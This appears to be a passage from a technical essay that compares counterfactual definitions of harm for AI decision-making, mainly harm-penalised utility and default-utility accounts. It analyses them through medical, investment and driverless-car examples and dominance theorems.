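They illustrate the formula with a restaurant bill of $100. The customary tip is 20%, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so d is 0.2. If Alice has only $5, a $5 tip does no harm, because she can't give more, but a $1 tip causes harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more is harmless, whereas maximising the waiter's utility would require tipping all $30.

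The default utility also deals with the omission problem. If d is Bob's utility without golf clubs, Alice does not harm him by keeping her clubs. But if she has bought him a set every year, d might be his utility with clubs, in which case keeping them does harm him. Beckers and colleagues accept that people will disagree about d, and they think disputes over whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain are partly about the right default.

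They also allow separate thresholds for harm and benefit. If guests at a child's birthday usually bring presents costing $15 to $20, a cheaper present is a harm, a more expensive one is a benefit, and one in that range is neither.

The causal account does not need a default action because it considers all the alternatives. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adapts this account to an AI system's expected harm but reintroduces a default decision for the comparison.

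### The two treatments on the rival account

Beckers and colleagues calculate a harm of 0.16 for treatment 1 and 0.20 for treatment 2, where Richens and colleagues have 0 and 0.10. They set the default utility at that of a patient who recovers, because such effective treatments exist. The model with three independent background factors shows where the differences come from:

| Patients per 100 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
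|---|---|---|
| Die, and would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Die, and would have lived only with the other drug | 16 | 6 |
| Die, and would have died whatever the doctor did | 4 | 4 |
| Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0 | 10 |
| Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16 | 20 |

Richens and colleagues count only the first row, because their default is no treatment. Beckers and colleagues add the second row, because they also compare each drug with the other. This brings each drug's total to 16.

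The remaining difference comes from four patients whom nobody could have saved. Treatment 1 has no effect on them and they die of the disease, so it does not cause their deaths. Treatment 2 kills them before the disease can. If we take away treatment 2 while holding fixed that the disease did not kill them, they live, so treatment 2 counts as the cause.

Treatment 2 is more harmful on both accounts, but for different reasons. On the account of Beckers and colleagues, the whole difference in harm between the treatments comes from patients who would have died anyway. The ten patients who would have recovered without treatment seem a much better reason to prefer treatment 1.

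### Is it harmless to treat nobody?

Beckers and colleagues object that a no-treatment default has an absurd consequence. A doctor who treats nobody would harm nobody, and so would do less harm than a doctor who gives treatment 2 and saves 30 more patients in every 100. On their own account, treating nobody harms 46 patients in 100, because 50 die and 46 of those would have survived on at least one of the drugs.

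This is a good objection to minimising harm with that default. It is weaker against harm-penalised utility, which also counts the lives that treatment saves. As we saw earlier, an agent maximising harm-penalised utility prefers no treatment to treatment 2 only if λ is above 3.

In another case from the earlier version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a doctor prescribes the standard drug, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor has clearly harmed the patient, but if the standard drug is the default, the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is a point of comparison, not a moral standard. To find out whether the drug hurt the patient, we should compare it with no treatment.

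The reply works for someone describing what happened, who can consider several defaults in turn. An agent that has to act needs one default to calculate its penalty, and the action chosen as the default is not penalized, however many people it hurts. This is true even if the default is called a mere comparison.

A default utility has the same problem. In another example from *Quantifying Harm*, Billy, who is healthy, walks past a hospital where five patients will die unless each receives a different organ. Beckers and colleagues set the default at everyone's current state of health, so killing Billy for his organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. In the example of the two treatments, however, they set the default at recovery because the doctor had effective treatments. If we also set the default at recovery for these five patients, leaving Billy alone harms five people and killing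 him harms one. Beckers and colleagues get the sensible answer by choosing a different default, and the obvious reason to choose it is that Billy has a right to his own organs.

### Objections to the rival account

Richens and colleagues argue that an action can be an actual cause of a bad outcome without being harmful. In their example, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to save him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier is shot.

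On the plain definition, the officer did no harm, because the soldier would have died either way. The rival account lets us hold fixed that the sharpshooter who was waiting for a rescue attempt did not fire. With that held fixed, if the officer had swum out, neither sharpshooter would have fired and the soldier would have lived. The account therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, because it compares the soldier's death with an outcome that could not have happened.

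The 2024 journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm* answers with a simpler case. An officer commands two soldiers, one of whom is a spy who does the opposite of whatever he orders. The victim is shot either way, by the loyal soldier if the officer gives the order to shoot and by the spy if he doesn't. Yet the officer seems to have caused the death only if he gives the order. Beckers and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem for theories of causation in general and set it aside. Setting it aside may be fair, but an agent that uses their measure will still miscalculate the harm in such cases.

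A similar problem affects their own example of a self-driving car. A stationary car is blocking the road, and the self-driving car can either swerve into a fence, which injures its driver, or do nothing and crash, which injures him more severely. His utility is 1 if unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the other car. With a default utility of 1, the formula in *Quantifying Harm* gives these results:

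- Swerving does a harm of 0.5. If we hold fixed that the car did not hit the stationary car, the driver would have been unhurt without the swerve.
- Doing nothing also does a harm of 0.5, because the best alternative was the fence.

A car that minimised this harm would have no reason to swerve. If hitting the fence left the driver with a utility of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the harm would be 0.6 for swerving and 0.4 for not swerving, so the car would choose the worse crash. Beckers and colleagues have a remedy called strict harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would have turned out worse, so swerving does no strict harm. *Quantifying Harm* omits this condition for simplicity, on the grounds that it rarely matters, but in this example it determines whether the car swerves.

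Richens and colleagues also object to comparing each action with the best alternative for each patient. That comparison gives Treatment 1 a harm of 0.16 only because some patients needed the other drug, and the doctor had no way of knowing which ones. Researchers usually measure the harms of a medicine against a placebo or control group, and Richens and colleagues think a definition of harm should allow that.

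The comparison also makes harm depend on which other actions are available. Suppose the hospital acquires a third drug that saves a random tenth of patients and kills the rest. No sensible doctor would use it, but it would have saved a tenth of the four patients in 100 whom nothing else could save. The harm of treatment 1 therefore rises from 0.160 to 0.164.

Another objection is that a default utility can't distinguish between two people who both affect the outcome. Eve plans to rob Bob but wouldn't dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice, who doesn't know this, keeps her clubs instead of giving them to Bob, and Eve robs him. The default utility must be high enough for the robbery to count as harm, but then Alice has harmed Bob too. If we use a default action instead, we can say that Alice's default is to keep her clubs, so she doesn't count as harming him.

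The last objection is computational. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action did harm is DP-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The time this takes probably grows exponentially with the number of variables, because there are so many sets of facts to hold fixed. Richens and colleagues note that the definition can't handle even their aripiprazole model, where doses and outcomes are continuous.

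Beckers and colleagues expect that most practical models will have few variables or can be simplified. They add that the simple but-for test is often enough and takes much less time. It isn't enough to distinguish the two treatments, though, because on that test each drug harms 16 patients in 100.

### Surgery or medication

To choose an action, Richens and colleagues subtract harm from utility, while Beckers and colleagues mostly consider an agent that minimises expected harm, with no separate term for utility.

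In one example, a doctor can either prescribe medication, which keeps the patient stable (utility 0.5), or operate. Surgery cures the patient (utility 1) with probability 1 − p and kills him (utility 0) with probability p. Surgery has the higher expected utility if p is below 0.5.

If the default utility is 1, minimising harm leads to the same choice. *Quantifying Harm* gives the expected harms as 0.5 for medication and p for surgery, but its own definition gives 0.5(1 − p) and 0.5p. These are lower because medication does no harm to a patient whom surgery would have killed, and a patient who dies in surgery would have had a utility of only 0.5 on medication. Surgery has the lower expected harm on either set of figures when p is below 0.5.

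Now suppose the patient has become used to the medication, so that 0.5 is a reasonable default. Medication then does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p, so the agent chooses medication. Beckers and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it captures the idea that one shouldn't risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is guaranteed.

But the agent refuses the operation whenever the risk of death, p, is above zero, even if the operation would cure 999,999 patients in a million. By contrast, an agent that maximises harm-penalised utility, with medication as its default action, operates at a 1% risk of death unless λ, the weight on harm, exceeds 98.

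### The driverless car and small probabilities

Beckers and colleagues accept that averaging harms can give answers that people reject. In their example, a manufacturer must decide how fast its driverless cars should go. The chance of a fatal accident per trip is one in a million at the speed limit and one in two million at 80% of the limit. A quick, safe trip has utility 1, a slower safe trip 0.9 and a fatal accident −1,000,000.

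| | Speed limit | 80% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | About 0 | About 0.40 |
| Expected harm, default utility 1 | About 0.50 | About 0.10 |
| Harm after reweighting | 0 | 0.10 |

Expected utility and expected harm both favour the slower speed, but in the example most people want the car to drive at the limit, even when they know the risks. To match this preference, Beckers and colleagues apply a weighting function w to the probabilities before averaging the harms. They divide trips into contexts, such as those where the car crashes only at the higher speed, and calculate

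Σ w(probability of the context) × harm in that context

People tend to treat a one-in-two-million chance as zero, so w gives it a weight of 0, while a near-certainty gets a weight of 1. This leaves only the slight harm of arriving later, so the faster speed is preferred.

Other risks seem to get too much weight. After the September 11 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, which led to more deaths overall. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people neglect risks they know from everyday experience and exaggerate risks they have only read about, although a recent bad experience can reverse this.

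This may explain the preference for speed, but it doesn't justify it. Over a billion trips, cars driving at the limit would kill about 1,000 people instead of 500. Beckers and colleagues suspect that people sometimes neglect familiar risks because they reasonably prefer to live a normal life. They leave policy-makers to weigh how people actually react against how they should react.

Their formula also has a technical problem, because the result depends on how finely the modeller divides the contexts. If she splits the safe trips into two million equally likely groups by some irrelevant detail, such as the last digits of the car's mileage, each group has a probability below one in two million and gets a weight of 0. The harm of arriving later then counts for nothing, and the two speeds tie. Heidari and colleagues, from whom Beckers and colleagues take the idea of weighting, avoid this by applying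 the weight to each person's total probability of suffering harm.

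## What does the dominance argument for penalising harm prove?

An agent with any positive λ prefers treatment 1 to treatment 2, because treatment 1 saves as many patients and harms none. Richens and colleagues base a general argument for penalising harm on cases like this. They call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and strictly less expected harm. If the default is no treatment, treatment 2 is strictly harmful because treatment 1 is such an alternative.

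### Options as points on a graph

Each option can be plotted as a point, with expected utility on the horizontal axis and expected harm on the vertical. The best options lie towards the bottom right. An option is strictly harmful if another option's point is lower and no further to the left. Treatment 2, at (0.8, 0.1), is strictly harmful because treatment 1, at (0.8, 0), is directly below it. The option of no treatment, at (0.5, 0), is also lower than treatment 2, but it is further to the left, so on its own it would not make treatment 2 strictly harmful.

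In the example of Alice's investment, cancelling the investment or multiplying it by any K below 1 is strictly harmful, because leaving it alone brings in more and does no harm. Values of K above 1 and up to 1.1 are also strictly harmful, because they bring in at most $110, which the clever trade matches without harm. Values between 1.1 and 20 are not strictly harmful, because only a larger K brings in as much, and a larger K does more harm.

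Leaving the investment alone is worse than making the trade, which adds $10 for certain. But it isn't strictly harmful, because its harm is zero, the lowest possible. The definition covers needless harm but not missed gains. An agent that always took the default would never do anything strictly harmful, even if it withheld treatment 1 and let 30 in every 100 patients die who could have been saved.

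A stricter test is whether an option is undominated, meaning no other option is at least as good on both counts and better on one. Leaving the investment alone fails this test.

### The theorem and its proof

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent maximising expected harm-penalised utility never takes a strictly harmful action, for any λ above zero. This holds for every utility function, environment and default action. The proof takes three lines:

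1. Suppose the agent picks a strictly harmful action a. Then some a′ has E[U | a′] ≥ E[U | a] and E[h | a′] < E[h | a].
2. Since λ is positive, −λE[h | a′] > −λE[h | a].
3. Adding the two inequalities gives E[U | a′] − λE[h | a′] > E[U | a] − λE[h | a], so a did not have the highest score and the agent would not have picked it.

The last line of the published proof has plus signs where it needs minus signs. With plus signs and λ = 1, the line would imply that 0.9 is less than 0.8 for the two treatments. The error doesn't affect the theorem.

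The same reasoning shows that the agent's choice is always undominated. If another option had more expected utility and no more harm, it would have a higher score. Randomising doesn't affect the theorem, because a random choice has the highest score only if every action it might pick has that score.

At λ = 0 the second line fails, but this matters only for ties, because an action with the highest expected utility can be strictly harmful only if another action has the same expected utility and less harm. An agent could therefore maximise expected utility, use harm only to break ties, and never take a strictly harmful action. This agent would still kill ten patients to save eleven. The theorem gives no reason to prefer an agent with λ = 100 to this one.

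### How little the proof needs

The proof uses no facts about harm. If h were the number of letters in a drug's name, the same three lines would prove that the agent never picks a drug with a longer name when one with a shorter name does at least as much good. So the theorem can't show that counterfactual harm is the right thing to penalise.

Other measures of harm have their own versions of the theorem. The agent in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* penalises the harm rate, so it never picks an action when another has a lower harm rate and an expected outcome at least as good. It can still pick an action that is strictly harmful on the measure of Richens and colleagues.

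For example, suppose that out of every 100 patients, a third drug saves 31 who would otherwise have died and gives chronic headaches to 20 who would have recovered without it. If living with the headaches has utility 0.95, the drug has an expected utility of 0.80, the same as treatment 2. Its harm rate is 0.20, against 0.10 for treatment 2, so an agent that penalises the harm rate picks treatment 2, which kills ten patients in every 100. If harm is measured by the amount of utility lost, the expected harm is 0.01 for the third drug and 0.10 for treatment 2.

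Any objective that rises with expected utility and falls with expected harm passes the dominance test, whatever its exact form. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for agents that make a series of decisions and want to keep several costs low. If the agent's overall score gets worse whenever one cost rises and the others stay the same, its best policy is undominated.

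Objectives that pass can still lead to very different choices. Suppose the agent subtracts λ times the square of expected harm. With λ = 10, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.7, so the agent prefers it to no treatment, which scores 0.5. With the ordinary penalty and the same λ, treatment 2 scores −0.2, so the agent withholds it.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem holds for every positive λ, so it can't help anyone choose a value. It also puts no limit on harm. Multiplying Alice's investment by 20 does more expected harm than anything else her assistant could do, but it is not strictly harmful, because no other option brings in $2,000.

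Suppose Alice's assistant found another option with an expected return of $2,001 and an expected harm of $1 million. That option would not be strictly harmful either. An agent with a λ as small as 0.001 would reject it, but because of its λ rather than the theorem. Avoiding strictly harmful actions is the minimum that harm aversion could require.

The theorem also takes the default action as given. If treatment 2 is the default, treatment 1 becomes the strictly harmful one, so a doctor can't use the argument to choose between the drugs until she has chosen a default.

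Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent calculates harm with the true causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful after the environment changes, but this holds only if the agent knows the new model. An agent with a wrong model avoids actions that are strictly harmful according to that model, which may not be the ones that are strictly harmful in reality. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents are unlikely to know the true model in complex settings.

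The result is still useful for comparison with outcome-only objectives, because Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every such objective is strictly harmful in some environment.

### Options that no penalty selects

Every choice the agent makes is undominated, but some undominated options are never chosen at any λ. Suppose treatment 1 is unavailable and there is a new drug, C. Out of every 100 patients, C saves 18 who would have died and kills 6 who would have recovered. The doctor must pick one option for everybody.

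| Option | Expected utility | Expected harm | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Drug C | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Drug C is undominated, because giving no treatment saves fewer people and treatment 2 does more harm. But drug C scores higher than no treatment only if λ is below 2, and higher than treatment 2 only if λ is above 4.5. No λ satisfies both conditions, so no harm penalty selects drug C, even though a doctor who wanted to save as many patients as possible without killing more than 8 in 100 would choose it.

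On the graph, drug C lies above the straight line between no treatment and treatment 2. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls such options unsupported, and notes that a weighted sum of objectives can miss them when the options are discrete. In the investment example, every K between 1.1 and 20 is unsupported too, because it lies slightly above the line between the $10 trade and K = 20.

Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, shows that a weighted sum can miss almost every undominated design. He tried 99 weights on a curve of 10,001 undominated designs, where the curve lay on the worse side of the straight line between its endpoints. Every weight selected one of the two endpoints. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, give a condition that rules this out. If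 the set of options, together with everything worse than them, has no dents or gaps, then each undominated option has some choice of weights that selects it.

Randomising fills in the dents, as *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) proves for a trade-off between performance and fairness. Suppose the doctor gives treatment 2 to a random 60% of patients and nothing to the rest. The expected harm is 0.06, the same as for drug C, but the expected utility is 0.68. Six more patients in every 100 survive than with drug C, so drug C is now dominated and the doctor loses nothing by ignoring it.

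The penalty still doesn't pick out this mixture. At λ = 3 every mixture of treatment 2 and no treatment has the same score, and at any other λ the agent chooses one of the two outright. A cap of 0.06 on expected harm would select that mixture.

De Weer and colleagues show that a cap can reach any undominated option if we set it at that option's level of harm. But the guarantee is weaker than for a penalty, because the chosen option may tie with a better one. For example, the two treatments have equal expected utility and both meet a cap of 0.1. If both are available, the agent might give treatment 2, which is strictly harmful. It would need an extra rule to choose the less harmful option in a tie.

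### Actions that are better in every state

A second dominance argument compares actions state by state instead of by their averages. A state is a full set of values for the background factors, which fixes how each action would turn out. One action statewise dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in some. An agent that chose the dominated action would do worse in some states and no better in any.

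Harm-penalised utility passes this test if the default is fixed. Write u(s) for the utility of action a in state s, v(s) for the utility of action b, and d(s) for the utility of the default. Suppose u(s) ≥ v(s) in every state. Then d(s) − u(s) ≤ d(s) − v(s), and so

max{0, d(s) − u(s)} ≤ max{0, d(s) − v(s)}

The left side is the harm of a in state s, and the right side is that of b. Averaging over the states gives a at least as much expected utility as b and no more expected harm, so a's score is at least as high as b's for any λ ≥ 0. If a is better in states with positive probability, its expected utility is strictly higher, and so is its score.

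The dominance argument covers some cases that the theorem about strictly harmful actions does not. Making the $10 trade statewise dominates leaving Alice's investment alone, and treatment 1 statewise dominates no treatment, so the agent never picks the worse option in either pair. But neither treatment dominates the other, because each saves 16 patients in 100 whom the other would not.

The proof also assumes that the averages are finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the St Petersburg game, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads and pays you $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. If utility is money, the game's expected utility is infinite. Adding $1 to every prize makes the game better in every state, but its expected utility is still infinite, so expected utility gives no reason to prefer the improved game.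 If the original game is the default and both games use the same flips, the improved game has a benefit of exactly $1 and no harm, so an agent that compares benefit with harm directly prefers it.

### Why the default has to stay fixed

The statewise argument fails if different actions have different defaults. Suppose the default for a passer-by who walks away is no treatment, but the default for anyone who starts treating a patient is the best medical practice. Out of 100 patients, 50 would recover untreated, 70 would recover with the passer-by's clumsy treatment, and 90 would recover with the best practice.

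Treating everyone now has an expected utility of 0.7 and an expected harm of 0.2, while walking away has an expected utility of 0.5 and no expected harm. If λ is above 1, the agent walks away, even though treatment would leave no patient worse off and would save a fifth of them.

Sawant and Stensrud describe a different problem, which arises when the default moves with each decision. In their hypothetical example, a hospital treating latent tuberculosis adopts a new treatment if it leaves at least as many patients better off as worse off, compared with the current one. They rank the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

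| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones would. The hospital therefore switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment, so under the same rule the hospital would switch back to no treatment. It would do so even if switching back carried a small fee, which would leave every patient slightly worse off than at the start.

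*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) traces such circles to rankings that depend on which options are available. With a fixed default, each action has a single score, so the ranking can't go in a circle.

An agent that penalises the amount of harm avoids this particular circle even if its default changes. With a positive λ, it switches treatments only if expected utility rises, so it can never return to the treatment it started with. It can still get stuck on the current treatment, as it does when treatment 2 is the current practice and treatment 1 becomes available.

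Even with a fixed default, the statewise argument does not extend to stochastic dominance, which depends only on the chances of reaching each level of utility, not on which outcomes belong to the same person.

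## Can an objective that looks only at outcomes avoid needless harm?

An outcome-only objective assigns a number J(a, x, y) to each combination of action, context and actual outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest average:

E[J | a, x] = Σ P(y | a, x) J(a, x, y)

Expected utility is the average of a score that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome. Many cost functions and the rewards used to train AI systems have the same form. An agent can estimate the average from records of contexts, actions and outcomes, without knowing what would have happened to the same person under a different action. Richens and colleagues prove two theorems, and they interpret these as showing that no such objective can reliably keep an agent from taking strictly harmful actions. An action is strictly harmful if some alternative does at least as much good and less harm.

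### The two theorems

Both theorems assume that the user cares enough about the outcome. Richens and colleagues call her utility outcome dependent for a set of actions if

max U(aᵢ, x, y) > min U(aⱼ, x, y)

for every pair of different actions aᵢ and aⱼ, where the maximum and minimum are over outcomes y. In words, the best outcome under either action is better for her than the worst outcome under the other. The condition fails for a patient who would rather be treated and die than go untreated and live. An agent choosing for her has nothing to learn, because the right choice doesn't depend on what the treatment does.

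The theorems are about changes in the environment, where the equations or background factors that produce the outcome may change but the user's utility function stays the same. The agent can retrain on any amount of new data, as long as it keeps the same objective J.

- If the user's utility is outcome dependent for the default and one other action, some change in the environment makes a strictly harmful action maximise her expected utility.
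- If it is outcome dependent for the default and two other actions, then for any outcome-only objective, some change makes a strictly harmful action maximise that objective.

An objective fails if even one of its highest-scoring actions is strictly harmful, so a tie is enough.

### The proof for expected utility

Suppose that after a change, half of patients would survive with a drug and half would survive without it, and that the two outcomes are independent. Out of 100 patients, 25 would live either way and 25 would die either way. The drug would save another 25 and kill the remaining 25.

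Giving the drug and withholding it both have an expected utility of 0.5, so either choice maximises expected utility. But giving the drug has an expected harm of 0.25 and withholding it has an expected harm of 0, so giving it is strictly harmful.

The general proof follows the same steps. It keeps only the best and worst outcomes under each action, makes the outcomes under different actions independent, and sets the probabilities so that the two actions have equal expected utility. This is possible because outcome dependence ensures that the two actions' ranges of utility overlap.

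An agent that used harm to break ties would make the right choice here. The theorem about all outcome-only objectives is more general, because it also covers tie-breaking rules that use only outcomes.

### Two environments with the same outcomes

The two treatments from earlier can illustrate the main step in that proof. In both of the environments below, 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive on either drug. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 in both. The environments differ only in which patients treatment 1 saves:

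| Patients per 100 | Would have lived untreated | Would have died untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on treatment 1 | 50 in A, 30 in B | 30 in A, 50 in B | 80 in both |
| Die on treatment 1 | 0 in A, 20 in B | 20 in A, 0 in B | 20 in both |
| Total | 50 in both | 50 in both | 100 |

Environment A is the original example, where treatment 1 harms nobody. In environment B, everyone who dies on treatment 1 would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.2. Both environments have the same row and column totals, so a trial would record the same survival rates in each.

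Treatment 2 is strictly harmful in environment A, and treatment 1 is strictly harmful in environment B. An objective that looks only at outcomes scores each treatment the same in A as in B. If treatment 1 has the highest score, the objective selects the harmful treatment in B, and if treatment 2 does, it selects the harmful treatment in A. If the two tie for the highest score, the objective allows the harmful treatment in both environments.

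Richens and colleagues consider building harm aversion into J by counting deaths after treatment 2 as worse than deaths after treatment 1. Suppose survival scores 1, a death after treatment 1 scores 0 and a death after treatment 2 scores −0.5. Treatment 1 then averages 0.8 and treatment 2 averages 0.7, so the agent picks treatment 1 in both A and B. This is right in A, but in B it kills 20 patients in 100 who would have recovered, when treatment 2 would have killed 10.

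The same problem affects a reward learned from people's feedback. In another example from the paper, an AI assistant manages Alice's health, and clinicians penalise it for doing worse than standard treatment. If the assistant keeps the reward it learned in A, it can fail in B. But if the clinicians rate new cases using their understanding of what the drugs now do, J changes and the theorem no longer applies.

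For other utilities, suppose we move a share φ of patients out of each of the two cells where both outcomes are good or both are bad, and into each of the other two. The expected harm rises by φ times the length of the overlap between the range of utilities under the drug and the range under the default. In the example, φ is 0.2 and the overlap is 1. (Richens and colleagues label the more and less harmful environments the wrong way round in their lemma, but the proof only needs one of each.)

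Both environments follow the rules of causal modelling. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) shows that for any joint distribution that fits the outcome distributions of the separate actions, there is a causal model that produces it.

The argument only requires that the objective rank the actions the same way whenever the outcome statistics are the same, so it also covers rules that aren't averages of a fixed J, such as a penalty on variance. Koch and colleagues express the underlying attitude as an axiom that the agent is indifferent between two situations with the same action, context and distribution of actual outcomes. They prove that adding this axiom to the usual ones for expected utility, applied to all potential outcomes, gives exactly the agents with outcome-only objectives.

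### Two exceptions

The theorem about all outcome-only objectives is too strong as stated. Suppose the objective J is 1 for the default action and 0 for every other action. J depends only on the action, and it is never strictly harmful because maximizing it always selects the default, which has zero harm.

The published proof excludes this case by restricting the agent's options. The agent must choose between two non-default actions or, if their harms differ at the start, between one of them and a random mixture of the other and the default. The theorem as stated doesn't include this restriction.

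In the two-drug example, no restriction is needed as long as the objective favours some treatment over none. An outcome-only objective can avoid failing in both A and B only if it favours withholding both drugs, and then 30 more patients in every 100 die.

The other exception arises when the user's utility under the default doesn't depend on the outcome. Suppose the outcome is the number that comes up on a roulette wheel, the default is not to bet, and utility is money won or lost. A bet then harms the gambler by exactly what she loses. Harm-penalised utility becomes

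J = U − λ max{0, −U}

which is an outcome-only objective and is never strictly harmful, however the wheel changes. Two bets that can each win or lose money meet the condition of outcome dependence, so the theorem should apply to them, but it doesn't hold. The overlap explains why: not betting has a single utility, zero, so the overlap has no length and changing the pairing can't change the harm. The theorem therefore needs the further condition that the user's utility varies under the default, as it does for an untreated patient who may live or die.

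### A dosing rule that fails after a change

Richens and colleagues also give a more realistic example, in which a variance-averse agent chooses a dose of aripiprazole. In their original model of the drug, outcomes vary more at higher doses, so the agent chooses less than the most effective dose of 19.3 mg a day and does less harm. When its weight on variance, β, is 0.015, it chooses 18.6 mg.

The environment then changes so that a patient's improvement at dose a includes an extra term, η(10 − 0.5a), where η is a standard normal random number. Improvement now varies widely among untreated patients, and the drug reduces that variation. Richens and colleagues report that for any β above zero, the agent's dose is less effective and more harmful than the most effective dose.

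Whether this is true depends on how a patient's outcomes at different doses go together. With β = 0.015 the agent picks 18.8 mg, and the formula for normal noise gives these results, in points on the symptom scale:

| | 18.8 mg | 19.3 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 10.39 | 10.40 |
| Expected harm if η is a separate random factor | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Expected harm if one factor drives η and the drug's varying effect | 0.115 | 0.104 |

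The published equation has a separate η, so the agent's dose does less harm than a dose of 19.3 mg would and isn't strictly harmful. The reported result holds if a single random factor drives both kinds of variation. Both versions predict the same distribution of results at every dose, so the example illustrates the theorem even though the example's stated conclusion doesn't follow from the published equation.

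A larger change, η(20 − 0.5a), does make the agent strictly harmful with a separate η. Variance now falls as the dose rises past 19.3 mg, so the agent raises the dose to 21.9 mg. The average effect drops from 10.40 to 10.28 points, while the expected harm rises from 0.87 to 1.28. The higher dose reduces variance partly by holding back the patients who would have improved most without the drug, so the variance penalty rewards the agent for harming them.

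### Ties and near-ties

The proof for expected utility has to construct an exact tie, because without one the agent never picks a strictly harmful action. Two real drugs would almost never have exactly the same survival rate. If treatment 1 saved one more patient in a million than treatment 2, choosing it in environment B would no longer be strictly harmful. The theorem therefore gives little idea of how often an agent that maximizes expected utility would do needless harm.

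Other outcome-only objectives can fail without a tie. One example is the earlier objective that scores a death after treatment 2 at −0.5. If treatment 2 improves in B and saves 81% of patients, it saves more people than treatment 1 and has less than half the expected harm (0.095 against 0.2). But it scores only 0.715 against treatment 1's 0.8, so the agent still picks treatment 1, and will keep doing so until treatment 2 saves nearly 87%. An agent that maximised expected utility would have switched already, so a penalty meant to prevent harm can cause more harm than having no penalty.

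The more serious worry about maximising expected utility is what happens near a tie. Suppose that in A, treatment 2 saves 80.1% of patients and treatment 1 saves 80%. For every 10,000 patients, the agent gets ten more survivors by choosing treatment 2. To get them, it kills 995 people who would have recovered untreated, whereas treatment 1 kills none. (Treatment 2 also saves 1,005 more of the patients who would have died.)

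Many people would object to this choice, but it isn't strictly harmful, because treatment 1 has slightly lower expected utility. The dominance argument therefore can't settle whether the choice is wrong. A harm-averse agent picks treatment 1 if λ is above about 0.01, so even a slight extra weight on harm is enough, though that weight still has to be justified.

### What each agent knows

Richens and colleagues contrast these failures with harm-penalised utility, which is not strictly harmful in any environment. The comparison is uneven because the harm-averse agent receives the true causal model after every change, while the agent with an outcome-only objective receives only data on outcomes.

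Suppose both agents know the true model. We can then calculate the expected harm for each action and outcome, and subtract λ times that amount from the utility. The result is a number for each combination of action, context and outcome, so it is an outcome-only objective for that environment. With λ = 1, the numbers are:

| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Survival on either drug | 1 | 1 |
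| Death after treatment 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Death after treatment 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average score of treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average score of treatment 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The column for A shows the objective that failed earlier in B because nobody had updated it. Harm-penalised utility succeeds in both environments because its definition includes the causal model, so its values change when the model does.

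Now suppose both agents have only data. Trials show 50% survival without treatment and 80% with either drug, whether the environment is A or B. The harm-averse agent can't tell which environment it is in, so it must make the same choice in both, or randomise in the same way. Unless it withholds both drugs, it too risks a strictly harmful choice. Richens and colleagues suggest penalising the greatest harm that the data allow when the model is unknown, but here that is 0.2 for both drugs, so the drugs tie.

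Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove a general version of this limit. They assume that the records cover every action and that no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. Data can then determine how an objective ranks every pair of policies, whatever the true joint distribution, only if the objective is additive. An additive objective is a sum of terms that each depend on one potential outcome, plus any terms that are the same for every action.

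A harm penalty isn't additive. If Y(0) and Y(1) are 1 when a patient would survive without and with treatment, and 0 otherwise, the harm of treating her is

Y(0) × (1 − Y(1)) = Y(0) − Y(0)Y(1)

The average of the product is the share of patients who would survive either way, which no trial can measure directly. For treatment 1, this share is 50% in A and 30% in B.

With three or more options, an additive objective can partly account for what would have happened under a different choice. Koch and Imai describe a judge who can release a defendant, supervise him or detain him until trial. The judge could add a penalty for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. That penalty depends on only one potential outcome, so its average can be determined from data. But an additive objective still ranks the drugs the same way in A and B, so it has the same problem.

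Extra assumptions can help. Koch and Imai show that with two possible outcomes, such as survival and death, every objective becomes additive if the options can be ordered so that moving up never makes anyone worse off. If we knew that treatment 1 never killed anyone who would have lived untreated, we could rule out B. But the survival rates are the same in both environments, so we would have to learn this some other way, such as by understanding how the drug works.

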